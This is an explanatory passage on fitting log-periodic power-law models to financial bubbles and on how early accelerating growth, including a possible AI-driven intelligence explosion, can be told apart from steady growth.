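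The parameter φ has no economic meaning. Measuring time in days instead of years changes it, while m, ω and the date of t_c stay the same.

Some analysts fit the price itself instead of its logarithm. Johansen and colleagues derived this version by assuming that a crash takes away a share of the bubble's gains rather than of the whole price. They used it for bubbles of two to three years, including the one before the 1987 crash, and kept the logarithm for longer periods.

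### Finding the best fit

A blind least-squares search over all seven parameters would be impractical, so the computer searches over only t_c, m, ω and φ. Once these four have values, the formula is a weighted sum of known curves, and ordinary regression gives the best a, b and c.

Even this search is difficult, because the error has many local minima. A small change in ω can put the wave out of step with the data, and a larger one can bring it back into step a cycle later. Early studies used a *taboo search*, which records the regions it has visited and avoids returning to them. Researchers then refined the best ten or so candidates with a standard local method. Other studies used a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters good candidates, but neither approach guarantees the best fit.

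Filimonov and Sornette simplified the problem by splitting the cosine in two:

c·cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ) = c₁·cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + c₂·sin(ω ln(t_c − t))

where c₁ = c·cos φ and c₂ = −c·sin φ. Both new coefficients are linear, so regression finds them along with a and b, and φ drops out of the search. That leaves t_c, m and ω. In six-month windows of the Shanghai stock index between 1999 and 2011, with t_c fixed at dates up to 90 days ahead, they never found more than three distinct minima in m and ω. At most 20 local searches from random starting points were enough to find them. Analysts still use this method, for instance in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), which applies it to the Iranian stock market.

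They also propose fitting the other parameters separately for each possible date t_c and recording the remaining error. Plotting this error against t_c shows how much worse the fit becomes when the date moves. If the curve is nearly flat, the data barely determine the date.

The new method finds the best fit more reliably, but with the same data, quite different dates for t_c can still fit almost equally well. *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles* (2010) reports correlations above 0.9, near the best fit, between ω and both t_c and φ. Changes in ω and φ can therefore offset a small change in t_c and bring the wave back into line with the prices.

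A deeper problem is that least squares treats each day's gap from the curve as a temporary error. In the original model, random shocks to the price are permanent, so they add up and the price wanders away from the curve. Geraskin and Fantazzini explain that fitting the curve directly to prices is then statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data need not bring the estimates closer to the true values. Lin, Ren and Sornette responded with a version in which shocks fade and the price returns to the curve. This makes direct fitting legitimate, and analysts can check whether the gaps shrink back towards zero, as they should. It also makes price movements partly predictable, which the original derivation had ruled out.

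### Many start dates and the confidence indicator

An analyst also has to decide when the bubble began. At first a bubble barely differs from ordinary growth, so its start date is not obvious, and the choice of date can change the fit. Sornette and colleagues recommend fitting the model from many start dates.

Sornette, Demos and colleagues introduced the *confidence indicator* in *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*. It turns these fits into a single number. In *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator*, Shu and Zhu (2019) calculate it for a given day by fitting the model to the previous 750 trading days, then to the previous 745, and so on down to 50, which gives 141 fits. The indicator is the share of these fits that meet a set of conditions.

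Their conditions allow ω from 2 to 25 and m from 0.01 to 0.99, much wider ranges than those in the table. But the fitted price must also stay within 15% of the actual price, the window must contain enough oscillations, a statistical test must detect the wave in the data, and the gaps from the curve must tend back to zero. They also require t_c to fall within a fifth of the window's length after the last day, so a 50-day window can give a date at most 10 trading days ahead, and a 750-day window at most 150. Any fit that passes will have the bubble ending fairly soon, partly because the conditions exclude later dates.

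The indicator is the fraction of windows whose fits pass, not the probability of a crash. It peaked at 0.27 during the Chinese bubble of 2007, so nearly three-quarters of the windows failed even then. The 141 fits are also not independent evidence. They all end on the same day, and the two longest share 745 days of prices, so one unusual run of prices can affect many fits at once.

Its value also depends on the choice of windows and conditions, so the same share of accepted fits can mean different things in different studies. *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018), for example, uses 691 windows, from 720 days down to 30 in one-day steps, and its own set of conditions.

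## Whether log-periodic fits have forecast crashes

Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich has publicly predicted when several bubbles would end, and a few of the dates were close. But most of the evidence for the log-periodic model comes from fits made after a crash. An analyst who knows when prices fell can choose the market, the start of the data and the limits on the parameters so that the fit gives the right date. Making the forecast before the crash removes most of this freedom, but a few correct dates don't show that the method beats chance.

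### Fits made after the event

In their reply to critics, Sornette and colleagues cite a study of 49 extreme falls in financial prices. It attributed 25 of them to bubbles that built up within the market, 22 to outside events and two to Japan's long decline in the 1990s. They conclude that about two-thirds of crashes come from within the market, but the study's count puts the share at about half overall and 61% for stock indices alone. Because the study started from the falls and looked back for bubbles, it could not count the bubble-like patterns that no crash followed.

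Lin, Ren and Sornette identified five bubbles in the S&P 500 index of US shares between 1950 and 2008, and noted that each had preceded a well-known crash. Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, checked this claim against a fixed definition of a crash, a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks. The index had 12 such crashes, but only two of the five bubbles, in 1987 and 1998, came before one. By this definition, the method missed ten crashes and gave three false alarms. The false alarms count more against the model than the missed crashes, because the model covers only crashes that follow a bubble.

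Even with hindsight, analysts' fits give different dates for the most famous case, the crash of 19 October 1987. In *Log-periodicity*, Grobys (2025) compares three fits to daily S&P 500 prices from January 1980 to December 1986. He reports that they put t_c 109, 158 and 294 trading days after the end of the data, and that the crash came after 202. The 158-day estimate is close to the market's peak in late August, so its accuracy depends on whether t_c should mark the peak or the crash.

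### Oil, Shanghai and a forecast that failed

Yan and colleagues describe two forecasts under the heading "Successful case studies". In June 2008, Sornette's group diagnosed a bubble in the price of oil. The price peaked on 3 July and began to fall steeply on 11 July, and both dates lie within an 80% window from 17 May to 14 July. The group calculated this window after the crash, using prices up to 23 May, and reports that the window confirmed the original forecast. The calculation kept only fits with t_c less than six months ahead, so it could not have placed the end of the bubble any later than that.

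The Shanghai forecast is better documented. On 10 July 2009, the group posted a 60% window of 17–27 July and an 80% window of 10 July to 10 August for the end of a bubble in Chinese shares. The Shanghai index fell by more than 5% on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August, and lost 22% in August. The peak was outside the 60% window but inside the 80% window. An unpublished update made five days after the forecast had an 80% window that closed on 3 August, the day before the peak. The forecast is still impressive, because Shanghai had been the best-performing of 89 major indices in the first half of the year and was the worst in August.

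It is hard to know how many other forecasts to weigh against these two. Yan and colleagues also mention a forecast for the Chinese bubble of 2005–2007, which the group announced at a hedge-fund conference but never published. A group can cite an unpublished forecast after it succeeds, so the record can leave out others that failed. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that US shares would rally briefly and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose by about a quarter in 2003. Sornette and colleagues list this work among the model's real-time applications without mentioning how the forecast turned out.

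Yan and colleagues also ran a test that does count false alarms, though it concerns rebounds from falling markets. They fitted the model to 11,662 windows of S&P 500 prices from 1950 to 2009. They learned from the data before 1975 which features of a fit tended to appear near a rebound, defined as the lowest price within 200 days on either side. They then used those features to raise alarms in later years. These alarms caught more rebounds than random alarms covering the same share of days would be expected to catch.

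Comparing the method's alarms with random ones is a sound way to measure skill, but random alarms are a weak baseline. A rebound by definition follows a fall, so a simple rule that raised an alarm after any steep drop might also have beaten chance. The authors also designed the method already knowing the whole price history.

### The sealed forecasts

In November 2009 the group began an experiment designed to rule out selective reporting. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* that they scanned thousands of price series each week and wrote up the forecasts they were most confident in. At first they published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They released the documents about six months later. This table gives the 60% windows from the first round.

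| Asset | 60% window | What followed | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped in the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the 90% window closed | Success |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed from 20% to 9% a year before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% | A real bubble, but already over |
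| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began in the window | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall over 32 days, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure; bubble still growing |

The seal prevented the group from hiding or rewriting a forecast, but the group acknowledges that it had not defined success beforehand. It was looking for a "change of regime", which Swissinfo explained as strong growth followed by moderate growth or decline, or the reverse. Almost any pause in a rising market could qualify. A news article on Phys.org, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), went further than the group by counting all four assets, including cotton, as showing a regime shift.

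The gold forecast shows how lenient this standard is. Its 90% window lasted almost eleven months, and a 13% fall at some point in so long a period would not be surprising. The price then recovered, and by September 2011 it was more than 50% above its December 2009 peak. The forecast correctly predicted a pause, but an investor who took it as the end of gold's rise would have sold far too early.

In the next round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven assets in May 2010 and gave dates for palladium, platinum, US property shares and the Nasdaq index. The Nasdaq forecast was clearly wrong. The index had peaked on 23 April, nearly three weeks before the forecast, and reached its low for the year on 2 July. The forecast's 60% window, 5 July to 12 August, began three days after that low.

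The November 2010 round comes closest to a scored record of forecasts. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) diagnosed bubbles in 27 assets and gave date windows for 25. They later graded themselves from −1 to 1 on a scale they call "somewhat subjective". They gave a 1 to 24 of the 27 diagnoses and to at least 15 of the 25 date windows. At least three windows received −1.

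The forecasts did call the November correction, but their fifteen successes are much less independent than they look and are closer to one success. At least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the date of the last price used, and 23 of the 25 windows at the 90% level had opened by that day. One worldwide fall could therefore make many of the forecasts look right at once. Jakarta's index, Starbucks, United Rentals and F5 Networks avoided the correction, and of these four only F5's window was scored 1.

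Cotton appeared in all three rounds. The last one gave it a 60% window of two days, 12–13 November 2010, and Woodard and colleagues scored this as a 1. Cotton fell sharply that month but then rose to more than $2 a pound in March 2011 before it collapsed. The group identified the bubble more than a year before it burst, but both of its end dates were too early.

### Very different dates that fit almost equally well

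One reason for such misses is that prices contain little information about t_c. Brée and colleagues call the log-periodic formula *sloppy*, a physics term for models in which large changes to some combinations of parameters barely affect the fit. They fitted Hong Kong's Hang Seng index over the 834 days before its 1987 crash, starting the search from 20,000 points, and measured how sharply the squared error curves in each direction from the best fit. The curvature in the most curved direction was more than a billion times that in the least curved. In the fit to log prices, the least curved direction was almost purely a change in t_c.

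Some of this contrast comes from the choice of units, because one day in t_c is a tiny step compared with one unit in the exponent. Brée and colleagues give a more useful measure in the same paper. They simulated 1,000 price series from a log-periodic curve, with noise similar to that around the Hang Seng in 1987. From about 60 trading days before t_c, the estimates averaged close to the true date. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95% range therefore runs from the present day to 60 days after the true date.

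Brée and colleagues regard this as a favourable case, since the artificial prices followed the formula and the 1987 crash fits it better than others do. Their argument that the windows in published forecasts are even narrower, and therefore overconfident, is hard to sustain for the forecasts above. If the standard deviation is half the time remaining, Shanghai's 60% window should have been about 11 days, and it was 10. The sealed window for London's FTSE 100 index should have been about 26 days, and it was 29. If the windows are too narrow, it is because real prices follow the formula less closely than the artificial ones.

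Their more serious objection is to how forecasters build the windows. Forecasters move the start and end of the data, refit the curve each time and treat the spread of the resulting dates as a probability distribution. Brée and colleagues point out that the dates vary because the data determine t_c so poorly, and nothing guarantees that the spread matches the true uncertainty.

Sornette and colleagues acknowledge the sloppiness but think a good procedure can deal with it. They use many start dates and keep many good fits instead of a single best one. They also refit the model to artificial series, made by reshuffling the gaps between price and curve in blocks of, for example, 25 days, which preserves patterns lasting up to about a month. These steps make the result depend less on one lucky fit. But every fit uses the same formula, so the spread of predicted crash dates doesn't account for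 the chance that the formula is wrong.

They tested their fitting method on 400 artificial series, each 240 days long, with the true t_c at day 300. The average estimate was day 296 with normally distributed noise and day 295 with fat-tailed noise, in which extreme values are more common. The standard deviation was about 20 days in both cases, or a third of the 60 days remaining, compared with half in the test by Brée and colleagues. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether such a forecast is useful than about the size of its error.

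The test also makes the date easier to find than it would be in a real market. Apart from the oscillations, the artificial price rises about 39-fold in 240 days. The noise is large but independent from day to day, so it largely averages out, whereas real shocks persist. The oscillations are also nearly three times as large as the theory allows, which helps to locate t_c. Because crash risk cannot be negative, c can be at most 0.007 with the test's parameters, but the test uses 0.02.

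### How often random prices look like a bubble

An analyst has to decide whether there is a bubble before asking when it will end. In 2006, Chang and Feigenbaum compared the log-periodic model with a simpler one without oscillations, using S&P 500 prices from before the 1987 crash. The simpler model explained the prices better unless they took the probability of a crash into account. Lin, Ren and Sornette replied that the log-periodic model clearly did better in their own version, in which prices return to the curve.

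The answer therefore depends on whether prices return to the curve. Researchers usually check this with the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. A strongly negative test statistic suggests that the gaps between price and curve tend to shrink towards zero. Many studies count a pass at the 1% level as a statistically significant log-periodic signature. If the test works as intended, only about 1% of series without that tendency should pass.

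Grobys examined how often this happens by chance. He drew at random, with replacement, from the monthly returns of the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022 and compounded the draws into 1,000 artificial price histories. These keep the market's average growth and its extreme months, but the random order destroys any oscillations that speed up towards a date. He fitted the log-periodic formula to every history, with the usual limits on the parameters, and ran the ADF test on the gaps. He repeated this with daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 1986 and daily gold futures from 2015 to 2024.

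| | S&P 500, monthly | S&P 500, daily | Gold, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random histories that pass at the 1% level | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Random histories that pass at the 5% level | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Standard threshold for the 1% level | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Corrected threshold for the 1% level | −5.24 | −5.19 | −5.05 |
| Result for the real prices | −3.23 | −2.62 | −4.62 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

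The standard thresholds fail because they were worked out for raw data, not for the residuals of a fitted curve. A least-squares fit with seven adjustable parameters follows each price history so closely that the residuals stay near zero even when the prices wander at random. All three real series pass the test at the 1% level with the standard thresholds, but none passes even at the 5% level with the corrected ones. For the years leading up to the 1987 crash, 81% of the random histories gave a result at least as strong as the real one.

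Drawing returns one at a time also removes the tendency of turbulent months to cluster. To preserve some of this clustering, Grobys repeated the monthly test with blocks of consecutive returns, about a year long on average, and the results hardly changed.

Proponents had reported far fewer false alarms. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette simulated 1,000 series of 400 weeks with GARCH, a standard market model in which volatility comes in bursts. Only two of the series looked log-periodic. Lin, Ren and Sornette later reported a similar rate, 0.2%. Grobys argues that GARCH models may be too simple to represent real markets, which would make these rates too low.

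But the studies also measured different things. The 0.2% is the share of series that both gave parameters within the accepted limits and passed the ADF test. Grobys searched only within the limits, so nearly every series could be given an admissible curve. Many of those curves had parameters at the edge of the permitted range, which a careful analyst might reject. His figures of 81% to 85% are therefore error rates for the ADF test alone, not for a full screening procedure with further conditions, such as the confidence indicator. Even so, a test that most random series pass adds very little evidence, so excluding false alarms depends almost entirely on the other conditions.

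Gold came closest to passing the corrected test, and its fit put t_c at about 20 December 2024. Its price rose by more than half over the following year.

### A singularity for the whole US stock market

Johansen and Sornette also applied the model to Dow Jones data on US share prices from 1790 to 1999. They estimated t_c at 2052, give or take ten years, the same date they gave for world population, and expected an abrupt change of regime then. The estimate reflects a rise in average growth, which Sornette puts at about 3% a year before 1930 and 7% a year from 1930 to 2000.

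More than twenty years later, Grobys (2023) repeated the exercise in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, using monthly S&P 500 prices from 1871 to 2022. The best fit put t_c in June 2050, with a reported 95% range from December 2043 to December 2050. Grobys concluded from this that the singularity would come significantly earlier than 2052.

The agreement with the older estimate is weaker than it looks. Without the oscillations, every fit put t_c at the earliest date the search allowed, immediately after the end of the data, so including the oscillations moved the date by more than 27 years. The 95% range is also far too narrow. Grobys ran the search from 11 starting points, which gave dates from 2038 to 2055, and averaged the results as if they were independent samples, although they all came from the same prices. The range therefore mostly measures how the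 search behaves, and adding more starting points would shrink it without adding information about the market.

Inflation, rather than imitation among traders, may explain part of the faster growth in share prices after the 1930s. The index is not adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices were about as high in 1933 as in 1871 but have since risen more than twentyfold.

The 2025 study used the same monthly prices and obtained a t_c in December 2025. Grobys did not offer this as a forecast, and the month passed without a crash, during a boom in AI-related shares. When he restarted the search from 500 random points, 263 searches succeeded. They gave dates from 2025 to 2174, with a median of 2118, although the median fit's squared error was only about 0.1% higher than the best fit's.

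Grobys also tested for accelerating prices with a more conventional method that does not use the log-periodic formula, and found mild acceleration in the monthly series (p = 0.04) but none in the daily prices from 1980 to 1986. In the test's equation, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the price. This produces double-exponential growth, which stays finite at any finite time, so a positive result is evidence that growth sped up but not that a singularity is coming.

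## How early accelerating growth can be told from steady growth

Forecasters may be able to tell that growth is accelerating even when they cannot date a singularity. How soon they can tell depends on how noisy steady growth would be, because a lucky run of years looks like acceleration at first.

The simplest model of noisy steady progress is a stationary noise model, which has a fixed average growth rate and random shocks drawn from an unchanging distribution. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such a model on the costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a shock. The shocks are permanent and add up, so the typical forecast error after t years is √t times the typical shock in a single year. They forecast each technology's cost from many past dates, and the actual errors grew with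 time about as the model implies, once it allowed for some correlation between successive shocks.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that steady growth means one doubling a year on average, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log terms. In a typical year, the quantity is then multiplied by something between 1.6 and 2.4. The true path, however, is a hyperbola. Its first doubling also takes a year, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 10 years, which makes B about 0.152, and the path is

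ln y = −(1/0.152)·ln(1 − 0.1t)

| Year | Steady growth | 95% range for steady growth | True path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4–3.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3–7.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.1–16 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.3–35 | 29 |
| 5 | 32 | 13–77 | 96 |
| 6 | 64 | 25–167 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 84–776 | 39,700 |

The true path stays within the 95% range until the middle of year five, after nearly six doublings. By then y is 54 instead of 23, and t_c is about five and a half years away.

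Even this is optimistic if the accelerating process also has shocks, because half of such histories would still be inside the range at that point. A better test uses the growth in each year, not only the total, and gives most weight to the latest years, where the two paths differ most. For an analyst who knows both paths exactly, the chance of choosing the wrong one is 17% after four years, 6% after five and below 1% after six.

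Shocks of 0.2 are also fairly small. Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for computer memory. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies about 0.55 for a technology whose cost halves every year. The true path stays inside the 95% range for just under six years with shocks of 0.38, and for 6.8 years with shocks of 0.55.

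### Why larger shocks cannot stand in for acceleration

Assuming larger shocks would widen the steady-growth range enough to contain almost any level of y, but it would not reproduce the true path, which gains 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.8 doublings in its first eight years. In the noise model, a positive shock raises the level permanently but does not affect later growth, so after seven good years the average forecast for the eighth is still one doubling. To match the true path, the shocks would have to be positive year after year, each larger than the last.

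With a standard deviation of 0.2, the extra growth in year eight is about ten standard deviations. Raising the standard deviation to 1 reduces this to two, but growth in the early years should then have varied by well over a factor of two in either direction. It did not, so larger shocks make the smooth rise to the final level very improbable. In Roodman's diffusion, by contrast, shocks feed into later growth.

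### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues also put the randomness inside the feedback. In their model, capability A rises in separate jumps, each of which multiplies it by 1 + h. The wait for the next jump is random, and jumps arrive at an average rate proportional to A^B. Each improvement therefore raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = B·ln(1 + h)

and makes the next average wait e^(−ℓ) times as long as the one before.

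As on the smooth curve, capability, A, becomes infinite in finite time if and only if B is above zero. For fully automated AI research, B is above zero when the returns to research, r, are above 1. The threshold stays the same when improvements vary randomly in size, as long as they are all positive and come from one distribution, so chance affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does. These results assume that the power law holds forever. If the arrival rate levels off at some capability, A stays finite.

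Li and colleagues take their illustrative values, B = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which bases B on estimates of r. In that paper's calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. If every improvement doubles capability, 17 months is the average of a wide distribution. The next table gives the date of the explosion itself, in months from the start.

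| Size of each improvement | Average t_c | 5–95% range | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Random waits average out only when they are many and short. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of t_c is 37% of its average. For a given average improvement size, t_c is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. The 37% rises to 49% if the sizes instead follow a skewed distribution for which Li and colleagues have an exact formula.

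### Uncertainty that does not shrink

In this model, uncertainty about the date of the singularity, measured in months, shrinks as the date approaches, but it stays the same as a share of the time remaining. After n improvements, each later wait is on average e^(−nℓ) times as long as the corresponding wait at the start. The rest of the history is therefore a sped-up version of the whole, with the same relative spread, whatever has happened so far.

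If each improvement doubles capability and B = 0.39, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When capability is doubling every month, for example, the explosion is probably two to seven months away. Even with every parameter known, a forecast's typical error is at least 37% of the expected remaining time. Better data can't reduce this error, because it comes from the random lengths of future waits between improvements. Better data could reduce much of the uncertainty about t_c in the bubble fits, which came from parameters that the prices barely determined.

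A response that takes twelve months has to begin while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the example, the doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so the response would have to begin before the feedback does.

Uncertainty about B can also make the average wait infinite. On the smooth curve, the wait is 1/(B × growth rate), which becomes very long as B approaches zero. Suppose that B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that growth is 15.4% a month, as in the example. The median wait is then 13 months, but there is a 5.4% chance that the wait exceeds 10 years, a 2.7% chance that it exceeds 20 and a 1.35% chance that it exceeds 40. The probability halves each time the horizon doubles, so waits of 10 to 20 years, 20 to 40 years and 40 to 80 years each add 4.5 months to the average. Every further doubling adds another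 4.5 months, so the average has no finite value.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected wait for an explosion is infinite whenever values of B just above zero have a positive probability density, even though an explosion is certain for every one of those values. Their more realistic illustration uses a distribution for r based on a published 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. A forecaster in this position can usefully report a median and a range, but not an average date.

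### How many improvements a test needs

To find the limits of detection, Li and colleagues consider an idealized observer who sees the first n waits exactly. The observer then decides once whether the arrival rate has been constant from the start or each improvement has raised the logarithm of the rate by ℓ. The observer knows the starting rate and ℓ, and wants at most a 5% chance of error whichever possibility is true.

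The law they derive follows from counting how much each wait reveals. After k improvements, the two possible log-rates differ by kℓ. A single random wait is a poor measurement of a log-rate, with an error of roughly 1, so it separates the two possibilities by about kℓ standard deviations. The squares of these separations add up:

ℓ²·(0² + 1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

The best threshold lies midway between the two possibilities, at half the square root of this sum from each. For a 5% error, that distance must equal z = 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

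n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

which is 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3) at the 5% level. The evidence grows with the cube of n because each wait is more informative than the one before. Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes only about a quarter more improvements.

When the decision comes, the expected remaining time is e^(−nℓ) times its starting value. The table compares the formula with the exact values that Li and colleagues calculated for B = 0.39.

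| Size of each improvement | Formula: number needed (time left) | Exact: number needed (time left) | Capability at the decision | 5–95% range of time left, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 (61%) | 130 (60%) | 3.6 times the start | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 29 (34%) | 30 (33%) | 17 times | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 8 (13%) | 9 (8.8%) | 512 times | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 3 (5%) | 5 (1.1%) | 100,000 times | 0.1–0.6 |

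The formula works well for small improvements but is too optimistic for large ones, because its derivation assumes that ℓ is small. The observer can decide when progress is only 1.7 times as fast as at the start if each improvement is 1%, but not until it is eleven times as fast if each is a doubling. The percentages give the expected time left as a share of the total expected at the start. The share left in a typical history differs slightly, averaging 9.9% for doublings in their simulations.

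The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of an improvement, which Li and colleagues treat as a free parameter that doesn't correspond directly to anything measured. It can be estimated from the yearly shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured. If steady growth consists of jumps of size ln(1 + h), its yearly variance equals the growth rate times ln(1 + h). Matching this variance to the historical shocks gives improvements of about 12% for transistors, 19% for hard disks and 38% for computer memory. At B = 0.39, the detection formula would then leave between a fifth and a third of the expected time. These estimates are crude because costs also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to new ideas, such as changes in demand.

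By the same conversion, the shocks of 0.2 and one doubling a year in the worked comparison correspond to improvements of about 6%. With B at 0.152, the formula gives a decision about halfway to t_c, which is consistent with the comparison's error of 6% after five of the ten years.

### What makes real detection harder

In practice, an observer rarely knows the starting rate and can only compare later waits with earlier ones, which gives weaker evidence of acceleration than comparing them with a known standard. Li and colleagues calculate that not knowing the starting rate probably raises the number of improvements needed by a factor of 1.59, though they have not proved it. For improvements of 10%, the number would rise from 29 to 45, and the share of time left would fall from a third to less than a fifth.

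The same problem affects the yearly comparison. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the variance of a forecast t years ahead is proportional to t + t²/m, where m is the number of earlier yearly changes used to estimate the average rate. The second term comes from the error in that estimate, and it grows faster than the first. If the analyst estimates the rate from ten earlier years of steady growth, the true path in the table stays within the 95% range for 5.3 years instead of 4.5. With five earlier years, it stays within the range for 6.2 years.

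Short baselines are common in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. But the index had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, the suspected turning point, so the test had little power to detect a break.

The observer is also unlikely to know ℓ. If any value above zero counts as acceleration, no fixed number of observations is enough, because ℓ could always be too small to detect with them. The observer therefore has to specify the weakest acceleration worth detecting, and a negative result then rules out only accelerations at least that strong.

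Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. The 5% error rate applies to a single test done at a time chosen in advance, but someone watching for an explosion will test again whenever new data arrive. In the worked comparison, if an analyst checked once a year for ten years, steady growth would fall outside the 95% range at least once in about 19% of cases.

Li and colleagues leave open the case in which acceleration begins at an unknown date. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) studies this kind of problem for continuous monitoring. One application is detecting a new wave of a pandemic, in which infections are steady at first and then rise roughly exponentially. The method is a version of CuSum ("cumulative sum"). For each possible start date, it adds up how much better a change on that date explains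 the data from then on, compared with steady conditions. It raises an alarm when the highest total passes a threshold.

They also prove a limit on the speed of any such alarm. If false alarms occur at an average rate α, the worst-case average delay is at least the time that the expected evidence takes to reach |ln α|. The limit holds when false alarms are very rare, and CuSum then achieves it. For improvements of 10% with B = 0.39, the limit gives a delay of about 30 improvements if the observer tolerates one false alarm per 100 improvements, or roughly one every five years of steady growth. Allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 improvements, or about one in fifty years, raises the delay to about 34. These figures are approximate because the false alarms are not extremely rare, but they show that a stricter standard adds little delay when the signal keeps growing.

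An unknown start date therefore need not be a severe handicap by itself. However, Liang and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the data behave before the change. Their method must also keep old data, because a new observation can make an earlier start date the best estimate. In one of their examples, the most likely start after two observations is the second observation, but an extreme third observation shifts it to the first.

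AI progress may not have a clear start date. Automation can spread through research one task at a time, so B might rise gradually instead of jumping from zero to its final value. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion, and that this makes its onset hard to identify. They add that much of the relevant data will be available only inside the companies that automate their research.

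Finally, nobody observes improvements directly, only imperfect signs of them such as papers, experiments and model releases. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released in October 2026. Three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 improvements, or weight them by importance, and each choice would produce a different series. Combining or dropping observations can never make the ideal test more powerful. A real observer might do better than this test only by using information that the growth model leaves out, such as direct measurements of how much research AI systems are doing.

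### Delays in the feedback

Improvements do not speed up research until someone uses them, and according to Chan and colleagues a training run alone can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D to their smooth model, so that the research workforce depends on capability D months earlier. With this delay, a true singularity is impossible, however high r is. During any period of D months, the workforce depends only on capability before the period began, which was finite, so the gain during the period is finite too. Li and colleagues also prove this result for the version with random improvements.

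The remaining growth is double-exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by r every D months, where D is the delay. If D is three months and r is 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay also hides the early acceleration. Suppose capability is flat before the start and the delay is three months. Without the delay, the smooth curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With the delay, capability at that point is only about ten times its starting level, and its growth rate is about 20% higher than at the start. Assuming a flat history exaggerates the slowdown, because the workforce does not improve for the first three months. Even so, a monitor would find very little acceleration in the first year.

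Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs, reducing feedback delays and allowing progress to keep accelerating. Ord shows that a singularity is possible if each round of feedback takes half as long as the one before. If the nth round instead takes 1/n months, there is no singularity, because the rounds add up to an infinite time.

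Ord thinks it very unlikely that the duration of a round of feedback can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If it stops falling and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, the growth rate will rise for a time and then settle at a new, higher level. Early in this process, the data could look just like the start of a hyperbola. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that AI companies report how long their rounds take, since this could help show how far the acceleration can go.

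### Ripples too small to see

In log-periodic bubble models, oscillations that speed up towards the critical time t_c are supposed to help locate it. Li and colleagues' model has the symmetry that underlies these oscillations, because each equal-sized improvement multiplies all later arrival rates by the same factor. They calculate the size of the resulting ripple in the average density of improvements, plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining.

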